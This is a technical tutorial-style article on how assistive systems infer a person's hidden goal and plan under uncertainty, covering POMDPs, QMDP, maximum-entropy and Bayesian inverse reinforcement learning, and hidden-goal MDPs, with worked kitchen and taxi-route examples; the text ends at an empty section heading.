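# Inferring a person's hidden objective in a shared task, and planning against a distribution over possible objectives

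## What an assistant can do with uncertainty about a person's goal

Goal inference means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what the person does. Engineers need it for assistants, machines that share a job with somebody, such as a robot arm that a disabled person steers with a joystick, a program that suggests folders, or a kitchen robot that fetches ingredients. An assistant usually has to act while several goals could still explain the person's behaviour. Having people state their goals up front only partly solves this problem. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that many goals lie on a continuum, such as the size of a bite of food or the exact spot for setting down an object, and that users cannot specify those precisely.

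An assistant that has inferred a person's likely goals must still decide how to act. Two assistants can watch the same person and arrive at the same probabilities, but one may act on the most likely goal while the other looks for an action that serves several. A third might put off helping so it can learn more. A simple made-up example, set in a kitchen, shows how much this choice matters.

A cook is making salad, soup or pasta. A helper can see everything in the kitchen but doesn't know which dish the cook has chosen, and at first gives each a probability of one third. The helper has time to fetch one item. A bowl saves the cook 5 minutes if the dish is salad and nothing otherwise. A pot saves 5 minutes for soup or pasta and nothing for salad.

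### The model, and the one thing missing from view

The vocabulary for problems like this comes from operations research, and most AI researchers use the account of it in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). The *state* is everything about the world that affects what happens next, such as where the vegetables are and whether the stove is on. An *action* changes the state, perhaps with some randomness. A *reward function* assigns a number to taking an action in a state, which in the kitchen is the minutes saved minus any minutes the helper wastes. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its *value* is the expected total reward from following it. Long-running problems usually discount later rewards, but the kitchen task is short enough to ignore this. When the agent can see the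 whole state, these pieces make up a Markov decision process, or MDP.

The cook's objective is one more variable, written θ. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call θ the reward parameters and let it stand for anything that specifies the task. For a coding assistant, it could be a set of tests that the finished program should pass. In the kitchen, θ is the dish. The helper knows how much a bowl is worth for each dish, but not which dish the cook wants.

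To learn about θ from behaviour, the helper must assume how a person with a given objective acts. This assumption is the *human model*, π_H(a | s, θ), which gives the probability that the person takes action a in state s when the objective is θ. For example, the cook might start by chopping vegetables with probability 0.8 if the dish is salad, and 0.6 if it is soup or pasta.

Where do such numbers come from? Often from the assumption that the person is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that better actions are more likely but mistakes happen:

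π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, given θ. The constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose the cook's only alternative to chopping is filling a kettle, β is 1, and values are in minutes. A 0.8 probability of chopping first for a salad then means that chopping first is about 1.4 minutes better, and a 0.6 probability for soup or pasta means that it is about 0.4 minutes better. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses this formula as a first guess about a new user, then corrects it with the user's observed habits. Others fit β to data. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) reports a β of 10 from 1,968 recorded cursor movements with known targets, but this figure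 means little outside that system because the size of β depends on how one measures cost.

Bayes' rule then turns an observed action into new probabilities. The helper's *belief* b(θ) is the current probability of each objective, and after the person takes action a in state s it becomes

b′(θ) = π_H(a | s, θ) · b(θ) / Σ_θ′ π_H(a | s, θ′) · b(θ′)

The cook is initially equally likely to be making salad, soup or pasta, and the probability of chopping is 0.8 for salad and 0.6 for each of the other dishes. When the cook chops, the assistant multiplies each dish's initial probability of one third by its probability of chopping, which gives 0.267 for salad and 0.2 each for soup and pasta. Dividing by the total of 0.667 gives updated probabilities of 0.4 for salad, 0.3 for soup and 0.3 for pasta.

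That shift is small, and its size depends on β. When β is zero, the cook acts at random, so chopping gives the helper no evidence about the dish. When β is very large, the cook always takes the better action, which is chopping for all three dishes, so the helper again learns nothing. Chopping is evidence only if the cook sometimes does otherwise, because the cook then chops more often for dishes that favour it more strongly.

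This update makes two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the true objective is on the list. If the cook is making an omelette but the list contains only salad, soup and pasta, Bayes' rule still divides all the probability among those three. The system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), which helps people steer a robot, explicitly allows for this and aims to leave the person's actions alone when none of its candidate goals fits. The second assumption is that the human model covers the different ways people do the same thing. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, store several policies for each goal, such as different orders of adding ingredients to an omelette, and average over them to get the likelihood of an action.

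Put together, the kitchen is a *partially observable* Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent cannot see part of the state and has to infer it from observations. Kaelbling and her co-authors had in mind a robot lost in an office building, unsure which corridor it was in. Fern and colleagues studied the special case that matters here: the world is in plain view, the person's goal is the only hidden component, the goal stays fixed until the task ends, and the observations that bear on it are the person's own actions. A helpful property carries over from the general theory. The belief is a sufficient summary of the past, so a helper who has the numbers 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and can see the kitchen gains nothing by also remembering how they came about. (Richer versions hide more. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers a person's beliefs about the world along with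 the goal, for people who may themselves be mistaken.)

### Bowl, pot or question

The simplest course is to help with the most probable dish. With the belief at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, that is salad, so the helper fetches the bowl, which saves 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 minutes on average. Javdani and colleagues call this approach *predict-then-act* and say most earlier work in their field used it. The system in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* still works this way. It keeps many weighted candidate goals, then treats the one with the highest weight as the person's true goal.

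Many predict-then-act systems wait until one goal is probable enough before they act. This avoids fetching a bowl too early, but the person gets no help in the meantime, which is a serious drawback in the kitchen example. If every further stroke of chopping has the same probabilities as the first, the cook has to chop eleven times in a row before the probability of salad passes 0.9, and the salad may be nearly done by then.

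Averaging over the dishes gives a different answer from the same belief. The pot is useful for soup and pasta, which together have probability 0.6, so fetching it saves 3.0 minutes in expectation. Salad is the most likely single dish, but the person is probably making something else. If the helper passes only "salad" from the inference step to the planning step, it loses the information that soup and pasta both need the pot.

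The helper could also ask. Suppose a question costs 1 minute and the cook answers truthfully. The helper then fetches the right item every time, for 5 − 1 = 4.0 minutes. To see this option at all, the helper has to plan with later information in view: asking saves nothing by itself, and its whole worth lies in what the helper does after the answer. In a POMDP the value of a belief is

V(b) = max over a of [ r(b, a) + Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b after a and o) ]

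where r(b, a) is the expected immediate reward and o runs over the things the helper might observe next. The last term is where the question earns its place, because V is much higher at a belief of (1, 0, 0) than at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). As Kaelbling and colleagues stress, the framework draws no line between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Asking competes with fetching on the same scale.

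Knowing the dish for certain raises the expected saving from 3 minutes to 5, so a question that reveals the dish is worth asking if it takes less than 2 minutes. Researchers call this 2-minute gain the *value of information*. They use *regret* to mean the shortfall against a stated ideal. Compared with an ideal helper who knew the dish from the start and saved 5 minutes, the bowl has an expected regret of 3 minutes, the pot 2 and the question 1.

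Information about the person's goal is useful to an assistant only if it improves the assistant's choice of action. Learning whether the dish is soup or pasta doesn't help this assistant, since both need the pot, but an assistant built to reduce its uncertainty as fast as possible would count it as progress. Ghose and colleagues found a similar problem with a cooking robot. Their robot and a person take turns working on one of 30 recipes, and only the person knows which. While salad and stew are both possible, the robot keeps gathering ingredients that both dishes need. It leaves the person to make the move that settles the dish, putting the kale in either the bowl or the pan, and so learns the dish without any conversation. In simulation, where a recipe took 18.7 steps on average, this method added 0.70 steps. A robot that weighed information gain together with progress on the likeliest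 recipe added 7.02, often because it took overly specific actions too early. One that updated its belief passively and helped with the likeliest recipe added 11.0.

The set-up probably explains part of that gap. The simulated people followed valid action sequences for the 30 recipes, and the robot's goal predictor had trained on 10,000 valid sequences for each of the same recipes. There were only two case studies on the physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The method added one step in the first and three in the second, while the baselines added between seven and ten.

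### QMDP and the helper that keeps waiting

Full POMDP planning takes a great deal of computation because each action leads to several possible observations, each observation to a new belief, and each belief to new actions, so the tree grows exponentially. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) reviews results showing that optimal planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so nobody expects an efficient general method. With no end point, an optimal solution may not be computable at all. Sampling-based planners that give up exactness are particularly weak at planning to ask questions. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) notes that they tend to spend their simulated runs on actions that bring rewards soon, and gathering information delays the reward.

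Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a shortcut that turns up again and again in work on assistants. It goes by the name QMDP, or hindsight optimisation. For each objective, solve the much easier problem in which the assistant knows that objective, and record the value Q_θ(s, a) of each action. Then average those values under the current belief and take the action with the highest average:

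Q_QMDP(b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a)

This formula uses the whole belief, which is why QMDP picks the pot over the bowl, but it doesn't account for how the belief will change. The future part of each Q_θ comes from a problem with a known objective, so taking the average assumes that the assistant will learn the objective right after its next action, whatever that action is. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes this as assuming that the uncertainty will "magically disappear".

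The helper could also wait half a minute while the cook rinses the knife. Rinsing is equally likely for all three dishes, so the helper's belief doesn't change. Waiting loses 0.5, and the best action afterwards is still to ask, for a total of 3.5. QMDP instead values waiting at 4.5, because a helper who knew the dish could, whichever it was, wait and then fetch the right item.

| Action now | Actual value (minutes saved, best follow-up) | QMDP value |
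|---|---|---|
| Fetch the bowl | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fetch the pot | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ask | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Wait | 3.5 | 4.5 |

So the helper waits. Half a minute later its belief hasn't changed, the calculation again gives 4.5, and if the cook is still doing something uninformative, the helper waits again. Ten of these waits use up the 5 minutes that the right item would have saved.

Waiting is a close second for all three dishes but the best action for none, since a helper who knew the dish would fetch the item at once and save 5 minutes. The bowl and the pot are each perfect for some dishes and useless for others, so waiting has a higher average. Sometimes choosing the close second is right. If a large pan saved 4 minutes whatever the dish, QMDP would rightly rank it above the pot. But the formula does not distinguish a real compromise like the pan from a postponement that looks like one.

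The error is always an overestimate. Write V_θ for the most that a helper who knew the dish was θ could save, which is 5 for each dish. To achieve the average of these three maxima, the helper would have to follow one plan for salad and another for soup and pasta, with the right plan in force from the start. An actual helper has a single plan, which can branch only on what the helper sees. That plan saves at most V_θ when the dish is θ, so its average saving cannot exceed the average of the maxima. Javdani and colleagues define the approximation by swapping the order of optimising and averaging (they minimise costs, so their estimate is too low). *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes two such overestimates. In the kitchen example, assuming that the helper already knows the dish gives a value of 5.0, and assuming that the helper learns it one step later gives 4.5, which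 is the QMDP value. The true value is 4.0.

*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler example. An agent is in one of two equally likely states and earns 1 for guessing correctly which one. It can also wait, which earns nothing and gives it no information. Guessing is worth 0.5, and no policy does better. QMDP values waiting at γ, the discount factor, which is at least 0.9 in this example. A tighter approximation in the paper, which reveals the state one step late, also ranks waiting above guessing. Krale and colleagues use such values as upper bounds, since they are never too low, and exact solvers can use upper bounds to discard bad options. But an assistant that chose its actions by these values would wait instead of guessing.

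The flaw makes assistants hesitate. Fern and colleagues observe that when the goal is very unclear, the heuristic will often prefer doing nothing. In their own kitchen game, one version of it held back until the probabilities leaned heavily toward one dish. A variant that scored each action as if the assistant would help once and then leave the person to finish alone acted sooner. The invented kitchen shows why. When later help isn't counted, waiting is worth −0.5, asking −1 and the pot 3.0, so this helper never waits, but it also never asks.

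### When the person's next move is the answer

Javdani and colleagues knew about the flaw and chose QMDP anyway. In their setting the user moves a joystick all the time, so evidence arrives whether or not the robot seeks it, and they cite work suggesting that people find it frustrating when a system treats them as an oracle to query. Suppose that in the kitchen example, instead of rinsing the knife, the cook next fills a kettle if the dish is soup or pasta, and never if it is salad. The helper then learns all it needs by waiting half a minute. Waiting is worth 4.5, as QMDP estimates, and the silent helper does better than the one who asks. If the cook fills the kettle with probability 0.9 for soup or pasta and 0.1 for salad, waiting is worth 4.0, the same as asking.

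QMDP gives 4.5 in every version, including the one with the knife. When its choice is good, that is because of the cook's behaviour, which the formula does not treat as a source of future evidence. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) notes more generally that any drop in uncertainty under QMDP is incidental.

Saying that an assistant "infers the goal" therefore leaves most of its behaviour unspecified, and two questions are worth asking about each system below.

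- How much of the belief reaches the planner? It may be only the top entry, or all the probabilities as they stand now, or the probabilities together with a forecast of how they will change.
- Does the assistant model the person's *future* actions as depending on the objective? Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, can treat the person as an outside source of evidence and stop there. In an assistance game, where person and assistant share a reward function that only the person knows, the person is another actor in the same environment, and what that person does next depends on θ and on what the assistant has just done to the kitchen.

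The second option depends heavily on the accuracy of π_H. Once this human model is fixed, finding the assistant policy that does best against it, called the *best response*, is a POMDP like the one above. But the helper now uses the model both to interpret what the cook has done and to predict what the cook will do. If the model wrongly predicts that what the cook does with the kettle will reveal the goal, the helper will wait for a signal that the cook never gives.

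## Taxi routes: estimating one reward from demonstrations

The chopping probabilities in the kitchen example were invented. A real assistant needs a human model, and one source is a record of what people did before the assistant existed. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such a record. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied it to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, which they believed was the largest IRL problem anyone had tried. The drivers had finished their trips before anyone fitted the model, so its predictions could not change where they went.

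GPS devices recorded 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The researchers matched the traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, fitted the model to a fifth of the rest, and tested it on the remaining 7,403.

### Learning what a road costs

The map sorts each road segment by type, speed and number of lanes, and each junction by how sharply the driver turns. Any route then reduces to 22 totals, such as miles of interstate or number of hard left turns. The model gives each of these features a weight, and the cost of a route is the weighted sum:

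cost(route) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θ₂₂f₂₂

P(route) = exp(−cost(route)) / Σ exp(−cost(route′))

The sum in the second line runs over the routes that share the same start and destination. Cost is negative reward, and θ here is the list of weights, which stays the same from trip to trip while the destination changes. Routes of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability by about 2.7.

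This resembles the Boltzmann-rational formula for the cook, but it applies to whole routes instead of single actions. Suppose three routes from A to B have equal reward, and two of them share their first road. An action-by-action model gives each first road a 50% chance, so the two routes that share a road get 25% each and the third gets 50%. The route model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues object to the action-by-action model because its predictions depend on the layout of the junctions, which has nothing to do with the driver's preferences. It can even make the best route less likely than a worse one.

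To fit the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess and computes how much of each feature the model predicts for the training trips. If the model predicts more interstate driving than the drivers did, the algorithm lowers the reward for interstates, and if it predicts too little, the algorithm raises it. This repeats until the totals match. The problem is convex, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The sums cover far too many routes to list, so the algorithm computes them by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start, adding up rewards road by road. For speed, the taxi model was also limited to a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

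Matching the totals does not fully determine the predictions. *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, a companion paper (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), gives the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate in a month. A model could match that figure by predicting that the driver avoids the interstate on every trip but one, and on that trip drives in circles for 136 miles. The *maximum entropy* principle rules this out by choosing, from the distributions over routes that match the totals, the one that spreads probability most evenly. This gives the exponential formula above.

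The researchers then gave each model the start and destination of the test trips and compared its most likely route with the real one.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin (an earlier IRL method) | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action, using its learned costs | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

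Learning costs from drivers worked clearly better than assuming they want the fastest route. The further gain from modelling whole routes was statistically significant but small, about two points on the stricter measure. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* reports 82.6% and 61.0% for a version that added traffic reports, time of day and a separate adjustable cost for each road segment. That version also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%, so the extra features may not explain all of the improvement.

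### One set of costs, many possible destinations

So far the model knows where the driver is going. A navigation device often doesn't, because drivers rarely type in a destination they know how to reach. Ziebart and colleagues handled this with Bayes' rule and the costs they had already learned. Write Z(x → g) for the sum of exp(−cost) over all routes from x to a destination g. After the driver has gone from the start to some point along the way,

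P(g | route so far) ∝ P(g) · Z(here → g) / Z(start → g)

The cost of the road already driven is the same for every g, so the comparison between destinations depends only on how much closer, in cost, the driver has come to each one.

Suppose a stadium lies to the west and an airport to the east. Each is 6 units of cost from the start, with one sensible route to each, and both are equally likely beforehand. The driver goes 1 unit west. The stadium is now 5 units away and the airport 7, so the ratios are e¹ = 2.72 and e⁻¹ = 0.37, and the stadium's probability rises to 0.88. In one case from the study, a westward start made three eastern destinations improbable, but the prediction between two western ones still depended mostly on how often drivers went to each.

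*Navigate Like a Cabbie* tested destination prediction on 1,881 trips without a fixed list of destinations. After a tenth of the trip, the most likely destination was on average 11.2 km from the real one, while the probability-weighted average of all the candidate locations was 6.7 km away. After 90% of the trip, the most likely destination was slightly closer, at 3.1 km against 3.3 km. An earlier system, Predestination, which assumes only that drivers cross a grid efficiently, did a little better at the 60% mark (4.5 km against 4.7 km) and worse near the start and end.

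The taxi system therefore has a full distribution over destinations but treats the costs as known, with one set of weights for all 25 drivers. If one driver leaves the interstate early out of personal dislike, the system will treat this as evidence about the destination. If the drivers share a bad habit, the system will fit it as a preference. Drivers' tastes do vary. In a survey of 21 students who drove regularly, no more than eight had the same favourite route for one familiar trip, whatever the time of day or weather.

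### Different rewards, same behaviour

Demonstrations alone can't make the system certain about the costs. Ng and Russell had already shown in 2000 that the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour has no unique answer. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes the whole set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. That set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good.

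Noisy behaviour carries more information than perfect behaviour, but it can still fit many rewards. For example, a driver might make the same trip every day and take the highway nine times out of ten. The highway takes 10 minutes and covers 8 miles, while the local road takes 15 minutes and covers 5. If each minute lowers the driver's reward by *a* and each mile lowers it by *b*, the local road's reward is 5*a* − 3*b* lower than the highway's, and odds of nine to one mean that this difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. Infinitely many pairs of *a* and *b* satisfy that equation, so the driver may care only about time (*a* = 0.44, *b* = 0) or about both time and distance (*a* = 1, *b* = 0.93).

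More records of this trip can't distinguish the two, because they predict the same behaviour on it. Their predictions differ on a new trip where the highway is 12 miles and takes 10 minutes, and the local road is 6 miles and takes 15 minutes. The driver who cares only about time would still take the highway with 90% probability, and the other driver with only 35%. The maximum entropy principle doesn't help, since it is a rule for choosing among distributions over routes, and both pairs give the same distribution for the original trip.

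Watching the second trip as well would resolve the ambiguity. If the driver took the highway on half of those trips, only *a* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.73 would fit both records. The taxi data contained many different trips, which probably determined the 22 weights much more precisely than in this example. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity, and lets the learner choose which environments to ask for. An assistant may not need to resolve it completely. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports a proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee that a learned reward will transfer to new ones, even when the data do not fully identify it.

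Until such evidence arrives, an assistant can keep all the candidates. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior over reward functions and update it using the action-by-action Boltzmann model:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) · exp(α · Σ Q\*(s, a; R))

The sum covers the observed actions, and Q\* and α correspond to Q and β in the cook's formula. The full formula also divides by the normalising term for each choice. For the driver above, the posterior would keep both explanations. If both were equally probable, it would predict the highway on the new trip with probability 0.63, which reflects the uncertainty left by the record. A point estimate would give either 0.90 or 0.35, without showing that the other explanation was just as plausible.

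Keeping the posterior takes a lot of computation, because each candidate reward normally requires solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir sampled the posterior by taking small steps through the space of rewards, and replanned only when a step changed the best policy. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that IRL systems used on real roads and robots generally still learn a single estimate. Their method learns a distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it, which avoids repeated planning. They say it is the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels, and tested it on tasks including two Atari games.

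### When the average reward is enough

Once the assistant has all the evidence it will get and must act alone, it doesn't need the whole posterior to maximise expected reward. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it can average the reward functions, weighting each by its probability, and plan for the average as if it were the true reward.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let n_π(s) be the expected number of times that a plan π visits state s, with later visits discounted. The value of the plan under a reward function R is

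V(π; R) = Σ_s n_π(s) · R(s)

Averaging over the posterior leaves the visit counts alone and averages only the rewards:

E[V(π; R)] = Σ_s n_π(s) · E[R(s)] = V(π; E[R])

Every plan therefore has the same expected value under the posterior as under the mean reward, so the same plan is best under both.

The derivation depends on two conditions. The visit counts must be the same whichever reward is true, or they could not be taken outside the average. The plan must also not branch on later evidence about the reward, because then the states it visits would depend on which reward is true. The result covers only expected value. An assistant designed to avoid the worst outcomes still needs the spread of possible rewards, and Bajgar and colleagues use their posterior to build risk-averse policies.

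The mean reward and the most likely reward can favour different routes. Suppose the assistant must recommend a route for the driver's new trip. It gives probability 0.6 to the driver caring about time and distance, in which case the local road is better by 0.6 units of reward, and 0.4 to the driver caring only about time, in which case the highway is better by 2.2 units. The most likely reward favours the local road, but the mean reward favours the highway by 0.4 × 2.2 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 units, because a wrong recommendation loses more reward if the driver cares only about time. This calculation assumes that a unit of reward matters equally in both cases, which behaviour alone cannot confirm. Ramachandran and Amir also warn that a posterior over rewards typically has several peaks, so the highest one may represent the rest badly.

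The mean reward is also different from an average destination. If the stadium and the airport are equally likely, the mean reward puts half the value at the stadium, half at the airport, and none in between. The average location is halfway between them, where nobody wants to go, although guessing it may keep the error in kilometres low.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the result to a robot that watches a person and then works alone. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and makes two staples when θ is below 1/3. If the robot starts with all values of θ equally likely and sees the person make two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. The robot can then make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. At the mean θ, these are worth 75, 15 and 50, so it makes the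 staples. It can average θ itself only because the reward is linear in θ; in general, an assistant has to average the rewards.

### The cook is still in the kitchen

In the kitchen example, with salad at 0.4 and soup and pasta at 0.3 each, a helper that maximizes the mean reward chooses the pot over the bowl. Predict-then-act goes wrong there because it gives the planner the most likely reward, not because that is a single reward function. But planning with the mean reward also has a flaw, which appears when the helper can ask, or wait while the cook rinses the knife.

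| Action now | Planning for the mean reward | Actual value | QMDP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the bowl | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Fetch the pot | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ask | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Wait | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The mean-reward planner assigns no value to asking a question, which takes a minute, because it would fetch the pot whatever the answer. QMDP makes the opposite error and overvalues waiting.

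The condition that no more evidence will arrive doesn't hold if the person keeps working, even if the helper never asks anything. The cook will soon fill a kettle or reach for the lettuce, and a good plan includes a response to each.

The other condition fails too, because what the cook does next depends on the dish. From the assistant's side, the probability of the next state is

P(s′ | s, a_R, θ) = Σ_a_H π_H(a_H | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

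where a_R is the assistant's action, a_H is the person's, and T describes how the two together change the kitchen. The person's objective θ has entered the dynamics, so the visit counts now depend on it.

This matters even for a helper that cannot learn anything more. Suppose it can leave the bowl on the left counter, where it saves 5 minutes if the dish is salad and the cook goes there. The cook goes there only when making salad, and always does then. If the chance of salad is 40%, the bowl saves 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 minutes on average. A planner that averages the rewards and the movements separately calculates that the bowl saves an average of 2.0 minutes if the cook goes to that counter, then multiplies by the 40% chance of the cook going there to get 0.8. It would choose to wipe the stove instead if that saved 1 minute for every dish. Its estimate is too low because it ignores that the cook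 goes to the left counter in exactly the cases where the bowl is useful.

This problem doesn't show up in routes recorded in advance, because the model can't affect a finished trip. But if a navigation system warns the driver about an accident, the rest of the route depends partly on the warning. A person who knows the assistant is learning may also choose actions to teach it, which standard IRL does not account for.

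### Learning the reward during the interaction

Recent methods estimate the reward while the person and the machine are still interacting. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) addresses robots that physically assist a person, where every trial requires effort from the user. The robot tries one way of assisting, measures the outcome, and asks the user whether this trial was better than the previous one. It keeps a posterior over what the user values and a separate model of how its settings affect that user, and it chooses each trial by the expected reduction in uncertainty about both. After the trials, it chooses the final setting by posterior mean reward.

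This fits the 2007 result well. The robot uses its uncertainty to guide the trials, when more evidence is coming, and relies on the mean once it has stopped learning. The separate averaging is sound as long as what users value gives the robot no further information about how their bodies respond. Park and Collins have so far tested the method only on 30 simulated users.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) goes further by putting the learner and the person in the same environment, where each affects what the other does. The two can also want different things. In one test, a robot and a pedestrian heading to different places cross paths at a crosswalk, and the robot should respect the pedestrian's right of way.

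The method has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the learner acts on its current policy, records how the other party responds, and adjusts its estimate of that party's reward to make the recorded behaviour more likely. Like the taxi fit, this update compares the model's predictions with what happened. In the outer loop, the learner changes its own policy to earn more of its own reward, accounting for how the change would alter the other party's responses and therefore the estimate. Exact gradients for the outer loop take a lot of computation, so the method shifts all the parameters at once in a random direction and measures the change. Mao and colleagues prove that the outer loop's gradient shrinks towards zero at a known rate. This shows that the procedure converges, but not that it finds the true reward.

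They compared the method with a learner that knew both reward functions, a learner given demonstrations generated from both, a cooperative method that assumes the two parties want the same thing, and ordinary maximum-likelihood IRL. The table gives the learner's average total reward (higher is better).

| Task | Both rewards known | Demonstrations from both | Bi-level method | Cooperative method | Ordinary IRL |
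|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception game | 5.03 | 5.12 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.89 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Crosswalk | −20.22 | −20.63 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network defence | −16.96 | −17.08 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

At the crosswalk, the bi-level method performed almost as well as the learner that knew both rewards, while the cooperative method and ordinary IRL did far worse. In StarCraft, where the two parties share a reward, the cooperative method was ahead by less than the variation between runs.

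The results of the deception game fit the paper's account less well. In this game, two agents try to reach a target without letting an adversary find it. Both of the supposedly unsuitable methods earned the learner more than the bi-level method did, and more than the learner that knew both rewards. Mao and colleagues call that fully informed learner an upper bound and judge success by closeness to it, so a score of 13.09 counts as a failure. The high score may be misleading, though, because the evaluation computes both sides' policies from the learned rewards, and a wrong estimate of the adversary's reward can produce an adversary that plays badly. The adversary did score worse with ordinary IRL than in the full-information game, but it scored better with the cooperative method. The results therefore don't show which learner would do best against the real adversary. The paper also reports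 that its final scores are within 5% of the two better-informed methods, but in this game 4.84 is about 5.5% below 5.12.

All the people in these tests were simulated. The bi-level method models the other party as responding to the learner, but it keeps only one estimate of what that party wants. If two destinations explain a pedestrian's first steps equally well, the robot plans for one of them. Its estimate doesn't represent the tie, so it has no basis for holding back until the next step shows which destination is right.

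## Opening doors and suggesting folders: the first hidden-goal assistants

In 2007, Fern and colleagues built an assistant for a person who pursues one goal from a finite list, such as one of eight dishes. Unlike the crosswalk robot, the assistant plans with a probability for every goal on the list. They published a longer account in 2014, with proofs and a third experiment.

### One problem for each goal

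As in the kitchen example, the goal is the only thing the assistant can't see, and it stays the same until the task ends. The person and the assistant take turns, and the assistant may use its turn to do nothing. They share an aim, which is usually for the person to finish in as few actions as possible. The human model is a policy π(a | s, g), which is the earlier π_H with the goal g in place of θ. The person it describes may act poorly.

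If the assistant knew the goal, it could use π to treat the person's response as part of the effect of its own action. For example, opening the north door would put the person one square north with probability 0.9. The problem would then be an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve.

Eight goals give eight such MDPs, which share the same rooms and doors but differ in how the person moves and what counts as finishing. The assistant spends the whole task in one of them without knowing which, a setup Fern and colleagues call a *hidden-goal MDP*. The bowl on the left counter is not a problem here, because each MDP pairs its own rewards with its own predictions of where the cook will go.

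Theorists now study a closely related model, the multi-environment MDP. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) defines it as a model in which the agent faces one of several possible environments without knowing which, and that environment stays fixed throughout.

### Why perfect planning is out of reach

In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that hidden-goal MDPs are as hard as general POMDPs in the worst case, even though the hidden part never changes. Deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward in a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time.

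This holds even if every action has only one possible outcome. That restriction makes general POMDPs NP-complete, which most theorists believe is easier. Hidden-goal MDPs remain as hard as before, because the person can still act randomly.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance task. Suppose the formula is "(x or y) and (not x or not y)". The person secretly chooses one of the two clauses in brackets as the goal and sets x by flipping a coin. The assistant then sets y and earns a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true. To be certain of the reward, the assistant needs a response to each coin flip that makes *both* clauses true, since either could be the secret one. In this example, it can do so by setting y to the opposite of x. With hundreds of variables, set in turn by coin flips and by the assistant, deciding whether such responses exist is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

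The coin flips are equally likely whatever the goal, so the assistant learns nothing useful about it until the task is over. Fern and colleagues call these cases pathological because the evidence comes too late to use, whereas people doing real tasks tend to reveal their goals early. Some real tasks do resemble these cases, though. Ghose and colleagues point out that pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing a batter, so a robot that only watches can stay unsure for much of the job.

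Recent theory supports the view that the person's randomness matters. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) studies planners that must do well in the least favourable environment. This problem is also PSPACE-complete in general, but the paper proves that it is only NP-complete when all transitions and observations are deterministic. For an assistant, that condition would hold only if the person's goal and situation determined their every action.

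### Suggestions the person can ignore

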